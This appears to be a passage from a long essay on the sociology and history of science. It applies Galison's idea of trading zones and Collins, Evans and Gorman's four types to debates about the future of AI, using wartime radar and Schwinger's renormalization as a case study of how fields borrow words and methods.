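# Power and vocabulary in debates on the future of AI: the trading-zone account

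## Who debates the future of AI, and what a trading zone is

In the history of science, a trading zone is a setting where groups with different languages and standards coordinate locally without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, developed the idea from the late 1980s onwards to explain how very different kinds of physicists cooperate. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, later divided trading zones into four kinds, according to whether the parties trade freely and whether they end up merging.

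The idea of a trading zone may also fit arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). People with at least five kinds of training take part. They read one another's charts and borrow one another's terms, but they often disagree about what would count as an answer.

### The five groups

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems. They want to know what a model can do and how to make the next one better. They settle these questions by experiment, training two versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that other laboratories can also run. They post papers on preprint servers months before publishing them at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and they also publish in the technical reports that AI companies release with a model.

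Rationalist forecasters are harder to place because no university department trains them. Their name comes from a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website for essays on how to reason well, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members ask when AI will match and then pass human ability, how abruptly that will happen, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. They accept trend lines and arguments from first principles, and they like people to state beliefs as probabilities and revise ("update") them as evidence comes in. Much of their work appears on LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and little of it goes through a journal.

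Economists study how AI affects output, wages and the division of income. A persuasive paper in economics either derives its result from a model with explicit assumptions or uses data to isolate a cause, for example by comparing workers who received an AI tool with similar workers who did not. Drafts can circulate for years as working papers before a journal publishes them.

Historians ask whether AI resembles steam power, electricity or the computer, and how long those technologies took to change ordinary work. They rely on archives and reconstructed statistics, and they tend to distrust comparisons that leave out the circumstances of either case. They write books and long articles, in journals such as *Technology and Culture*. Economic historians are closer to economists and use many of their tools.

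Security scholars study war and relations between states. AI matters to them as a source of national power. They want to know whether a race to develop it makes war more likely, and what might deter a state from attacking a rival that is pulling ahead. Their evidence comes from past crises, official documents, war games and formal models of bargaining, and they publish in journals such as *International Security* and in think-tank reports for officials.

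The five groups overlap. An economist may work for an AI company, and many machine-learning researchers read LessWrong. Galison answers a similar objection about physics in *Trading with the Enemy*. He says a scientific subculture does not have to be pure, but it has to stay similar enough over time for an observer to recognise it again. Its practices also have to "travel in packs", so that someone who shares one of the group's methods will probably share its standards of proof and its idea of good work. Economists and machine-learning researchers easily meet both conditions. Historians who write about AI are a looser group, and the line between rationalist forecasters and machine-learning researchers who work on AI safety is unclear in places. This matters because Galison would not speak of a trading zone where no such packs exist.

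### The words in circulation

Eight terms come up again and again in what these groups write to one another.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the hardware that supplies it |
| Scaling | Improving models by increasing their size, their training data and their compute |
| Timelines | Estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, most often the human level |
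| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, "fast" or "slow" according to how long it lasts |
| p(doom) | A person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend it to pursue |
| Recursive self-improvement | A process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn |
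| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task |

"Compute", "scaling", "benchmark" and "capability" belong to the working vocabulary of machine-learning engineering. "Timelines", "takeoff" and "p(doom)" are rationalist terms that LessWrong and allied forecasting groups made common. Both vocabularies now include "alignment", "recursive self-improvement" and "superintelligence".

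### Galison's problem

Galison's *Trading Zone* starts from three groups in twentieth-century physics: theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each had its own journals, conferences and preprint circles, and universities increasingly admitted graduate students as one kind of physicist or another. One group could change without disturbing the others. When quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before.

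This picture conflicted with an argument by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions. Kuhn held that two communities with different beliefs about what exists, and about how to find out, cannot fully translate each other's claims. He was thinking of scientists before and after a revolution, whereas Galison's theorists and experimenters had these differences while working at the same time and often in the same building. By Kuhn's criteria, they should have been unable to work together. Galison recalls that he had wanted a picture of layered strength, like a New England stone wall, but had ended up with plywood that was coming apart.

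Galison took the idea of a trading zone from anthropology. People from very different cultures can trade as long as they agree on the exchange itself. Someone might swap a salt shaker for a statuette that may have been a religious object to its first owner and may be an ornament to the new one. Galison gives a real case from Colombia, where some peasants believed that a banknote hidden in a godparent's hand at a baptism would receive the blessing in place of the child. Once spent, the note would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners did not share this belief, but a peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, and both sides depended on such dealings.

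Physics offers a closer parallel to disputes over AI. In the early 1900s, several theorists disagreed about both the size and the nature of the electron's mass. Max Abraham took the electron for a rigid charged sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field but thought the sphere flattened as it moved. Einstein refused to derive mass from electromagnetism at all. Yet when Kaufmann and Bucherer measured how electric and magnetic fields deflect fast electrons, the theorists all accepted that the results bore on their theories. After seeing Kaufmann's figures, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein suspected a flaw in Kaufmann's experiment, but he still calculated predictions for the experimenters to check.

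So the parties needed only enough shared understanding for one task. Galison calls this understanding thin, and he thinks its thinness makes cooperation possible. The same could hold for AI. People who mean different things by "intelligence" might still agree that a particular test score or rate of economic growth would be evidence against one of their views. It is harder to tell whether they have agreed on any such measurement.

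### Jargon, pidgin and creole

Galison draws on linguists who study contact between peoples to explain how prolonged trade produces a language, and he distinguishes three stages. A jargon is a few shared terms. A pidgin is a simplified language that combines elements of at least two others, serves a limited purpose and is nobody's native language. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it.

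His linguistic example involves force as well as trade. The Motu people, in what is now Papua New Guinea, used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule the colonial police, many of whom were not native Motu speakers, adopted and extended it. They used it with the men they arrested, some of whom had high standing at home, and when those men returned to their villages the language gained prestige there too. Linguists call it Police Motu.

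The smallest scientific jargon Galison can find consisted of one number. Around 1990 two Norwegian mathematicians counted the curves of a certain type that fit on a certain surface and got 2,682,549,425. A group of physicists working on string theory, using methods the mathematicians could not follow, got 317,206,375. Neither side understood much else about the other's work, but both could see that the totals differed. The Norwegians then found and corrected an error in their computer program and got the physicists' answer. Joint papers followed, then conferences and graduate programmes.

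Galison's example of the pidgin stage is a textbook on quantum field theory that the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote in two volumes in the 1960s. The volume for experimenters gave rules for calculating what happens when particles collide and left most of the proofs to the volume for theorists. Experimenters could get correct numbers without adopting the theorists' view of what a field is. Biochemistry has reached the creole stage, where students train in the field from the beginning instead of coming to it as chemists or biologists.

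Not every jargon gets that far. Some of the mixed Korean and English speech of the early 1950s vanished when the fighting stopped. "Neutronics", a joint field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, more or less died out.

### Shared objects and fluent outsiders

Groups can also cooperate without building a shared language. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which the heiress Annie Alexander founded and funded in 1908. She wanted a record of Californian wildlife before it disappeared. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to contribute to science and enjoyed the camping. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was hard to stop them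 from hitting animals on the head, which ruined the skulls.

According to Star and Griesemer, strict collecting methods and boundary objects helped hold this together. The methods set out how people should work but left them to their own reasons for doing it. A boundary object is a thing or idea that several groups use in their own ways while recognising it as the same. California was one. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails, campsites and places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show "life zones", an abstract ecological category.

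Galison regards a boundary object as a limiting case of the trading zone, something like a list of words without the rules for combining them. A chart of the compute used to train successive AI models could be a boundary object. A machine-learning researcher sees it as a predictor of performance, and a rationalist forecaster sees evidence for when advanced AI will arrive. An economist can read it as a record of investment, a historian can compare it with earlier steep curves, and a security scholar can see compute as something one state could try to deny another.

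The remaining way to communicate is for someone to learn the other side's language. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialty's work and add to it, from interactional expertise, fluency in the specialty's language without the ability to do the work.

Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary precision, so a four-kilometre detector would succeed because of its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detector would need. It had not, and Barish granted that the change might introduce new noise, though only of a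 kind he thought engineers could remove. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, in which judges compare written answers and try to spot the outsider. The rules favoured him somewhat, since they excluded mathematics and personal questions and let editors remove differences of style that might give him away. Even so, he needed nearly a decade in the field to pass.

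Collins and Evans's example of contributory expertise is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whom the sociologist Brian Wynne studied after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills. The farmers knew how their flocks grazed and how the land behaved, but government scientists made poor use of that knowledge. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers could contribute without talking like physicists, but that the scientists needed to learn enough of the language of sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew.

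Collins and Evans also complain that people use "trading zone" and "boundary object" in a "lite" way, to calm their worries about communication between fields without looking at how it works. The complaint also applies to the AI debate, since calling it a trading zone explains nothing until somebody has checked what each group learned from the others.

Galison's geometers and string theorists met as rough equals, and each had something the other wanted. He allows that trade can be far more lopsided. At the extreme, he imagines a group so powerful that nothing passes to it from the weaker side, though he doubts that so complete a case has ever existed. Short of that extreme is vocabulary dominance, in which outsiders must use one group's terms to be heard while that group need not learn theirs. An economist who writes about takeoff has learned a forecaster's word. It is less obvious that forecasters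 have had to learn the economist's words in return, or that the economist gave up anything by borrowing the term, since it can be used with unchanged methods. A borrowed term can also carry an assumption with it. Anyone who offers a timeline, for example, has already accepted that there is an arrival to put a date on.

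## Four kinds of trading zone, and what "enforced" means

*Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2007) sorts trading zones by why people adopt another field's language and what happens to their own discipline afterwards. An economist, for example, may borrow a forecaster's word because it is useful, or because they have learned that nobody listens to people who avoid it. Economics may then carry on much as before, or slowly turn into a branch of something else. Collins, Evans and Gorman thought that other writers often used "trading zone" for any partnership between disciplines that produces a shared language. Their abstract, reprinted on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, describes the voluntary growth of a new language community as only one of four possibilities.

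*Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone* (Rosbach 2010) sets out the two axes. One runs from collaboration to coercion, and the other from a heterogeneous group, whose members keep distinct cultures, to a homogeneous one, whose members have come to share a culture.

| | The parties stay different | The parties become alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaboration** | Fractionated trading zone: the Berkeley zoology museum | Inter-language trading zone: biochemistry |
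| **Coercion** | Enforced trading zone: slaves rowing a Roman galley | Subversive trading zone: Microsoft Windows, VHS video |

These are ideal types, pure cases for comparison, and real exchanges often fall between them. In *Contextualizing neuro-collaborations*, Littlefield, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2014) describe a brain-imaging experiment on lie detection that they ran as a team of social scientists, a humanist and a neuroscientist. They place collaborations like their own somewhere between fractionated and subversive.

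### Voluntary exchange

In an inter-language trading zone, the language that the parties build for their exchanges becomes the basis of a new culture. Biochemistry is one example, and Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*, add their own field, science and technology studies. A few sociologists, anthropologists, historians and psychologists who shared an interest in how science works saw that they needed one another's expertise, and went on to found a society, journals and a discipline.

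In the same journal issue as the 2007 typology, Jeff Shrager describes a case at an earlier point on this path. BioBike is an online computing platform whose programming language biologists and programmers extend together. The terms they add run as code, and the two groups also use them as a pidgin when they talk.

In a fractionated trading zone, the parties cooperate by choice but do not merge. Collins, Evans and Gorman divide this type in two, according to what sustains the exchange. In the boundary-object form, the parties coordinate through a shared object instead of a shared language, as the museum's collectors and biologists did with the map of California.

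In the other form, some people acquire enough interactional expertise to interpret for the rest. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. They had to be fluent in steel-making as well as in Japanese and Portuguese. In a separate article, Ribeiro argues that the language barrier helped by keeping people with clashing beliefs and customs from confronting each other directly, with the interpreters acting as buffers. Collins, Evans and Gorman, in a passage that Littlefield and her co-authors quote, write that an interactional expert keeps a special role only because the two cultures remain apart. An economist who could talk to machine-learning researchers about their work as easily as those interpreters talked about steel, and who still did economics, would belong in this kind of zone.

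### The two coerced kinds

In an enforced trading zone, an elite keeps its expertise "black boxed", so the other participants can see what goes in and what comes out but not how it works. People in power tightly control access to the elite's knowledge. The elite makes little or no attempt to learn what the others know, and nobody tries to reduce the difference between the two cultures. On a Roman galley, for example, the slaves row in return for food, water and their lives. They learn only enough of the Romans' language and culture to follow talk about simple tasks, and the Romans have no wish to assimilate them.

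In a subversive trading zone, the weaker culture does not survive as a separate one. Collins, Evans and Gorman write that authority arrives "by institutional means" in an enforced zone, whereas in a subversive zone it gradually supplants the alternatives until it becomes "the socially appropriate response". Households bought VHS recorders and offices installed Windows without any official telling them to. As more people bought them, the other options dwindled, and users became alike because they had nothing else to use.

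The two types differ in how the dominant party treats outsiders. An enforced zone needs a gatekeeper because the elite's position depends on keeping others out of its knowledge. In a subversive zone, the dominant party gains from every newcomer, as Microsoft did when people learned Windows. People can join easily but have difficulty leaving later.

It is harder to tell a subversive zone from an inter-language one, since the parties end up alike in both. One clue is how many parent languages the shared language has. A creole has at least two, and Rosbach notes that a native speaker of either will not fully understand it. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) adds Galison's view that nobody can impose an interlanguage, because it comes only from interaction. If economists, forecasters and machine-learning researchers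 were building one, it should contain terms and ways of reasoning from all three. If economists and forecasters both speak the forecasters' language, with nothing added, that language has only one parent, which suggests a subversive zone.

Even this clue depends on when somebody looks. Littlefield and her co-authors quote a passage in which Collins, Evans and Gorman return to biochemistry after it has acquired departments and textbooks. Its culture is now so strong that new recruits must abandon whatever ideas they bring with them, although the chemists and biologists who founded the field chose to merge. Vocabularies about AI could have the same history. The people who first argued about takeoff on internet forums were free to pick their terms, but a graduate student who joins the argument now finds the terms already there.

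This distinction separates two complaints that critics of the AI debate can easily confuse. A vocabulary that spreads looks subversive, because nobody can stop an economist from writing "timelines" and the people who made the word common are glad to see it used. Closed models and data look enforced, because a company can refuse an economist's request to examine how people use its system. Economists could resist a vocabulary through their own journals and writing habits, but they cannot open a company's records that way.

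The two kinds of coercion may still reinforce each other. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is "parasitical" on practice, meaning that a fluent outsider's grasp of a specialty's language will wither or become distorted without regular talk with people who do the work. They say this idea needs testing. If it is right, companies that stop talking to outsiders will slowly damage the outsiders' fluency as well as their access to data. Historians or economists might then keep using engineers' words after the engineers have changed what they mean by them.

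### Is market lock-in coercion?

The coerced row groups Windows and VHS with a slave ship because of lock-in, the idea that people can get stuck with an inferior product because so many others already use it. Lock-in applies to goods that become more useful as more people own them, such as fax machines. It could also apply to vocabularies, since a word is more useful when more readers know it.

Some economists reject the VHS example. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, summarises the case that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make in their book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*. Betamax, the rival format, gave a technically better picture, but buyers could not see the difference on the televisions of the late 1970s. VHS recorded for longer, which mattered to anyone taping a long film or a football game. On this account, buyers got what they wanted, and it is a myth that the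 superior format lost.

Lock-in to a dominant standard can also end, as it did with VHS. Techdirt's *The Broken Windows Fallacy* (2002), a technology blog post, pointed out that DVDs were already forcing VHS off the market. The major film studios had stopped releasing films on VHS by the end of 2006, according to Hammack's *Goodbye VHS, farewell fair use* (2006), a radio commentary.

The point about recording time is a stronger objection than the point about DVDs, because it offers a reason for the spread of VHS that involves no pressure. A household that wanted a film while the shops stocked little but VHS still needed a VHS machine, whatever happened ten years later. The change of format didn't give households back their choice either, because they moved from one dominant standard to another on terms that somebody else had set. Hammack complains that a Supreme Court ruling in the 1980s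 had left Americans free to copy films and programmes for personal use, and that the digital formats were taking this freedom away.

Collins, Evans and Gorman use "coerced" for any exchange in which a party cannot realistically refuse the terms. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, since coercion usually involves one person threatening another. Nobody threatened the buyers of video recorders, who each lived with the effects of what other buyers had done. Someone who insists on the ordinary meaning will say that the subversive type describes a loss of options and does not belong in the same row as the galley.

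For vocabularies about AI, the disagreement is about why a term spread. "Timelines" might have spread because, like the longer tape, it does a job that the alternatives do badly. Or it might have spread because people needed to use it to get a hearing from those who already did. The two explanations lead to different predictions about rival terms. Suppose an economist has another word that does the job equally well. If forecasters adopt it, or at least answer arguments that use it, the success of "timelines" is no sign of pressure. If they ignore those arguments until someone restates them in rationalist vocabulary, usefulness cannot be the whole explanation.

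### What an observer could check

The definitions of the four types lead to four questions that an observer can ask about any exchange.

| | Inter-language | Fractionated | Enforced | Subversive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access to knowledge? | The parties together | Each party controls its own and shares some | The elite alone | Almost nobody; newcomers are welcome |
| Who learns whose language? | All help to build a new one | Nobody has to, though some people learn the other side's | The weaker side learns a little of the elite's | Everyone learns the dominant party's |
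| Do differences survive? | No, a new culture replaces both | Yes | Yes | No, one culture replaces the others |
| Is leaving costly? | Not for the founders | No | Yes, because an institution can punish or withhold | Yes, because there is little left to go to |

None of the four is enough alone. Restricted access, for example, also occurs in voluntary trade. Robert Evans, in the same journal issue as the typology, describes economic forecasters who run private clubs. Subscribers get privileged access to the forecaster, who gets privileged access to what they know. When an AI company briefs a few academics under a confidentiality agreement, the arrangement could be a club of this kind or something closer to a galley, depending on whether the company's researchers want to hear anything back and what the academics lose if they decline.

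The question about language is the easiest to answer from published texts, because they show the writers' vocabulary. In healthy trade, both sides learn from each other. Gorman and his co-authors describe how one of them, the political scientist Shannon Conley, spent about three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver. The staff at first feared that she had come to look for damaging information about them. She learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, and did it so well that the researcher teaching her photographed the result as an example for others. He learned basic sociology from her and encouraged her to lead a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation.

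One-way learning is a warning sign of coercion, but it isn't enough to establish that coercion exists or what kind it is. Murphy and colleagues cite research by Mills and Huber on anthropology and education. Few ideas passed between the two disciplines, and only from anthropology to education. Mills and Huber attribute this partly to education's lower status as a discipline, an explanation that doesn't require anthropologists to have withheld any knowledge. If historians quote machine-learning papers and machine-learning researchers never quote historians, differences in prestige might be enough to explain it.

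A shared word can also mislead. Murphy and colleagues quote Nerlich's remark that buzzwords such as "responsible innovation" create something like a trading zone, where people of different backgrounds can communicate without being too explicit. "Alignment" might work this way. If an engineer, a philosopher and a civil servant mean different things by it and still cooperate, the word is a boundary object and the zone is fractionated, but counting how often each of them uses it would show only agreement. The word is evidence of a subversive zone only where newcomers have replaced their own meaning with someone else's.

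Surviving differences can be equally hard to see from outside, because finished products tend to hide them. *Zones of (un)certainty*, which applies Galison's general idea of a trading zone to medical AI, describes how the annotators who label data turn uncertain and conflicting judgements into "ground truth", the answers that a system treats as correct. Someone who saw only the labels would not guess that the annotators had disagreed. A single agreed forecast may hide disagreement in the same way.

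Participants notice things that the finished product doesn't show. Littlefield and her co-authors coined the term "disciplinary double consciousness" for the dissonance a scholar feels between their home discipline and the one they are working in. They argue that researchers should learn to recognise and use this feeling, because it could help keep a mixed team's work from becoming plain neuroscience. An economist's continuing unease about using a forecaster's terms is therefore weak evidence that the two cultures remain distinct. Once the unease has gone, the economist may have become fluent in both languages or may have adopted the forecasters' culture in place of their own.

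It also matters which differences the observer looks for. Rosbach studied a bioinformatics group at Virginia Tech that included biologists, computer scientists and engineers. The main divide was between members who had worked in industry, who saw knowledge as something to make useful products with, and members from academia, who cared more about research and publications. Rosbach had expected it to be between disciplines. In the AI debate, a company economist and a university economist may likewise differ more than an economist and an engineer with the same employer.

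Leaving is the hardest of the four to study, because the people who left are absent from the conversation. A survey of people who write about AI timelines will miss a historian who tried the vocabulary, disliked it and went back to other work, as well as anyone who was never invited to take part. Evidence about coercion has to include such people and what they lost by refusing. The case looks enforced if a company or funder withdrew something from them, and subversive if they only lost readers, without anyone deciding to punish them.

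### Zones inside zones, and zones that change

Collins, Evans and Gorman describe trading zones as sometimes "nested" inside one another, and Murphy and colleagues add that any tradition takes part in many zones at once. So economics need not be in only one kind of zone. Economists inside an AI company may work with its engineers as equals, in a fractionated zone, while the company denies outside economists access to its data. Economics could also be in a subversive zone with rationalist forecasters, whose vocabulary anyone can use, and in an enforced zone with AI companies.

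Zones also change type over time. Gorman proposed a three-stage account in 2002, before the joint typology. At stage one the parties share no expertise, and someone sets the goals in isolation and passes them down to specialists to carry out. At stage two some members have interactional expertise and translate for the rest, and the parties negotiate their interests. At stage three some have contributory expertise in more than one field, and the group develops a shared way of thinking about the problem that combines its members' perspectives into something new.

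Gorman's stages and the later types overlap. Stage one resembles the enforced zone, and stage two resembles the fractionated zone that relies on interactional expertise. Stage three is close to the inter-language zone, and Murphy and colleagues suspect that a fully shared way of thinking marks the point at which a trading zone ends and a new discipline begins. But none of the three stages corresponds to the subversive zone. Gorman's sequence tracks how much expertise the parties share, so greater sharing looks like progress. It does not account for a group that has a common language because one side has given up its own. That possibility is the main addition in the 2007 typology, and anyone who judged the AI debate by Gorman's stages alone would probably miss it. Collins, Evans and Gorman later wrote another chapter, "Trading Zones Revisited", in *The Third Wave in Science and Technology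 Studies*, edited by Caudill, Conley and colleagues (2019).

Lekelia Jenkins tested the typology on a dispute between the US National Marine Fisheries Service and the shrimp industry over a device that keeps sea turtles from being caught in trawl nets. She followed the trading zone as it began, changed and failed. In the passage that Rosbach quotes, she finds that zones changed type when the parties developed new goals, or when the trade no longer met their existing goals. Most of these changes could be abrupt, but the move to interactional expertise took longer because people had to learn a new way of speaking and get to know one another better.

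Jenkins also proposed replacing the typology's axis from different to alike with one that measures how much language the parties share. She argues that better communication carries more information across, and that this information can change the culture that receives it. If she is right, learning another group's language always changes the learner at least a little, and a discipline that becomes fluent in machine-learning or rationalist vocabulary should expect to become more like the group it learned from. Collins is a partial counterexample, because he spent years learning to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist and remained a sociologist. But he was one person who could return to his own discipline, while the ideas that economics or history absorbs from AI may reach whole cohorts of students.

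Her finding about speed matters for the AI debate. A government order, a company's new publication policy or a war can turn a voluntary exchange into an enforced one within weeks, and reversing the decision can end the compulsion just as quickly. Interactional expertise returns more slowly. If outsiders lose touch for a few years with the people who build AI systems, they will regain access to the data when the laboratories reopen, long before they can discuss it as fluently as they once did.

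## Borrowed words and borrowed methods

A discipline that learns another group's language may change as a result, but Galison argues that the weaker party does not always do all the changing. He is answering an objection to his own theory, which is that the word "trade" suggests a free agreement between equals, whereas groups that work together in science often differ widely in money, prestige and authority. Talk of trading might then hide the fact that one side sets the terms. In the extreme case, the stronger group would remake the weaker one to resemble itself.

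Galison replies with a comparison from the history of empire. Historians once wrote as if London had reshaped Delhi and Paris had reshaped Dakar without changing themselves. He thinks historians had largely abandoned this view by the end of the 1960s. Accounts of French impressionism now have to include Japanese prints, and accounts of jazz have to include West African music. He then looks for the same two-way influence in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with electrically charged matter. Julian Schwinger in the United States and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Japan rebuilt this theory just after the Second World War, and both had spent part of the war on radar research.

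### How radar changed theoretical physics

Before the war, radio engineers ranked well below theoretical physicists in American universities, and physicists controlled the wartime radar programme. In 1943 Schwinger joined the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which was developing radar. Milton (2008) recounts in *Julian Schwinger* that he soon became its leading theorist, although colleagues seldom saw him because he worked at night.

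The two groups needed each other. Accurate radar uses very short waves. As Galison explains in *Pragmatism at War* (2001), the wires, capacitors and resistors of an ordinary radio were about as long as these waves, so they acted as antennas and were useless as circuit parts. Engineers had to build circuits from boxes, cylinders and other hollow pieces of copper, but could not calculate how these would behave. The physicists knew the relevant theory, Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields, but had no experience designing radio equipment.

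The physicists first tried to solve the problem completely, by finding the fields throughout the inside of the copper. The shapes were far more complicated than any they had dealt with. The engineers also kept changing them to get more power or less noise, so a solution for one shape was soon out of date.

Radio engineers had an older way around such difficulties. When they designed a radio, they replaced the loudspeaker on paper with an equivalent circuit, a simpler circuit with the same relation between input and output, so they did not have to calculate how the speaker's cardboard vibrates. They treated the speaker as a black box. This kind of black box is a deliberate simplification and keeps nobody out, unlike the closed expertise of an enforced trading zone. Schwinger's wartime task was to find equivalent circuits for microwave devices, and from it he learned to leave out whatever did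 not affect the relation between input and output.

Schwinger's *Tomonaga Sin-Itiro* (2008), the text of a memorial lecture he gave in Tokyo in 1980, describes the remaining question of how strong the waves coming out of each arm of a junction are when a wave of known strength enters one of them. For a junction with three arms, the answers fill a table of nine entries, whatever the shape of the copper in between. Physicists call this table a scattering matrix.

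After the war, Schwinger carried this habit into pure physics. *Memories of Julian Schwinger* (2014) gives an example from his 1947 lectures, about how protons and neutrons scatter off one another. At fairly low energies, two lengths are enough to predict the result, so experiments at those energies reveal little else about the force between the particles. The physicist Gregory Breit did years of painstaking calculations in nuclear physics, apparently without ever appreciating this.

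The more famous result was renormalization, which rescued quantum electrodynamics from infinite answers. An electron's own electromagnetic field adds to its mass, and when theorists calculated the addition they got infinity. No ordinary experiment measures this addition separately, however. An experimenter measures only the sum:

observed mass = mechanical mass + electromagnetic mass

A theorist can therefore use the measured value in the equations and ignore the two parts. The same kind of step works for the electron's charge. By December 1947 Schwinger had a finite prediction for the strength of the electron's magnetism, and it agreed with new measurements. In the Tokyo lecture, he traced renormalization back to his work on waveguides, the hollow copper channels used in radar. That work had taught him to set aside any inner structure that an experiment does not probe.

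This is good evidence that the engineers influenced him, although he was speaking 35 years after the war, at a memorial where he was looking for parallels between his life and Tomonaga's. He also mentioned that physicists already knew the scattering matrix. A wartime paper on it by Werner Heisenberg reached Tomonaga by German submarine. Milton describes two further influences. While studying the radiation that electrons emit in circular accelerators, Schwinger learned to take the electromagnetic addition to mass seriously. Then in June 1947 experimenters announced results showing that corrections theorists had calculated as infinite were small and measurable. The engineers did not supply the mathematics, and their influence would not have been enough without the experiments, but they probably helped persuade Schwinger that an answer could be complete without describing what happens inside.

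Galison tells a similar story about Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb. Engineers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing waste in barrels, each holding less uranium-235 than they thought could start a chain reaction. They had not allowed for the water in the barrels, which slows neutrons and greatly reduces the amount needed. Feynman was horrified. Over the following months the engineers pressed him for rules covering different concentrations and container shapes, and he worked them out. A few years later he introduced Feynman diagrams, with rules that even non-experts could follow to calculate how electrons and light particles collide. In this essay, Galison infers the link from the similarity between the two sets of rules, without testimony like Schwinger's.

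### Who supplies the grammar?

Galison writes that some anthropological linguists think that when unequal groups develop a contact language, the subordinate group often supplies the grammar and the dominant group supplies the words. He suspects something similar happened with radar, where the engineers provided ways of calculating and the physicists provided the terms. He calls the pattern "suggestive" and adds that it may not be universal.

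He does not name the linguists, and the evidence from languages is mixed. The claim about words holds for many Caribbean creoles, which took most of their vocabulary from the English or French of the plantation owners. Linguists disagree about where the grammar came from. Some trace it to the West African languages of the enslaved people, and others to the settlers' everyday speech or to a general human ability to build a language out of fragments. Police Motu, the case that first excited Galison about the subject, fits badly because its words came mostly from Motu even though the British were in charge.

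The radar case also fits the conjecture imperfectly. According to Milton, Schwinger put his results into terms that engineers could understand, such as impedance, which measures how strongly a circuit opposes an alternating current. Schwinger recalled that long before he finished with radar he was "speaking the language of the engineers". So during the war the physicists did much of the calculation but expressed it in the vocabulary of the less prestigious engineers. Galison's pattern better fits the years after the war, when Schwinger was writing for other physicists about masses and charges.

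A simpler explanation is that writers choose words their readers know. Power affects which readers people need to reach, but it does not decide every choice of words. Tomonaga disliked using impedance for waveguides because current and voltage have no unique definition there. He proposed a version of the scattering matrix instead, but wrote that electrical engineers, not just theoretical physicists, should have a say in the choice.

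This limits what anyone can learn by counting words in writing about AI. If economists' papers fill up with "timelines" and "scaling", the count shows whom the economists want to reach, and probably who has prestige, but not whose reasoning the papers follow. Someone who searched Schwinger's papers on the electron for the vocabulary of radio engineering would probably find little of it, and would miss an influence that Schwinger himself described. A word count could similarly miss an economist's influence on a forecast that uses rationalist vocabulary throughout but gets its numbers from the economist's growth model. A group whose vocabulary dominates the debate may therefore still take its methods from outsiders.

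### Four depths of borrowing

Groups can borrow words and methods from each other, and also questions, standards of proof (ideas of what would settle a question) and pictures of what exists (ideas of the things and causes that the world contains).

| What the borrower takes over | In the radar case | What it could look like in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Schwinger states his results as impedances | An economist writes "takeoff" instead of "a sharp rise in growth" |
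| A question | Physicists ask what comes out of a junction, instead of what the fields are inside it | A historian who studied how factories adopted machines starts to ask when human-level AI will arrive |
| A standard of proof | Physicists accept an equivalent circuit as a complete answer | A security scholar accepts a trend line where they once wanted evidence from past crises |
| A picture of what exists | Little changes; physicists still believe in electrons and fields | An economist comes to see intelligence as a single quantity that grows with compute |

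These don't have to happen in order. Schwinger dropped the engineers' words when he returned to pure physics but kept their idea of what counts as an adequate answer. His picture of the world hardly changed. Milton calls his approach conservative, because he took the existing theory of fields at face value and showed that its infinities affected only the mass and the charge. Similarly, an economist could avoid the word "takeoff" but begin to treat a benchmark score as proof of what a system can do in a workplace.

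It is easy to move from a method to a picture of what exists without noticing. Galison describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener made this move during the Second World War. Wiener wanted to help gunners hit German bombers by predicting a pilot's next moves from his past behaviour. His predictor corrected its own errors, and he came to regard the pilot as a self-correcting device of the same kind. He and his colleagues then extended the analysis to the gunner, and later to thermostats, heartbeats and people reaching for a glass. In 1950 he wrote that "as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines", reasoning that the only fruitful methods for studying human behaviour also work on machines. Wiener called this programme cybernetics, and economists, anthropologists and physiologists took it up.

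People can take a similar step with AI, from using benchmark scores as a method of comparing two models to adopting a picture in which intelligence is whatever the benchmark measures.

### When one field moves into another

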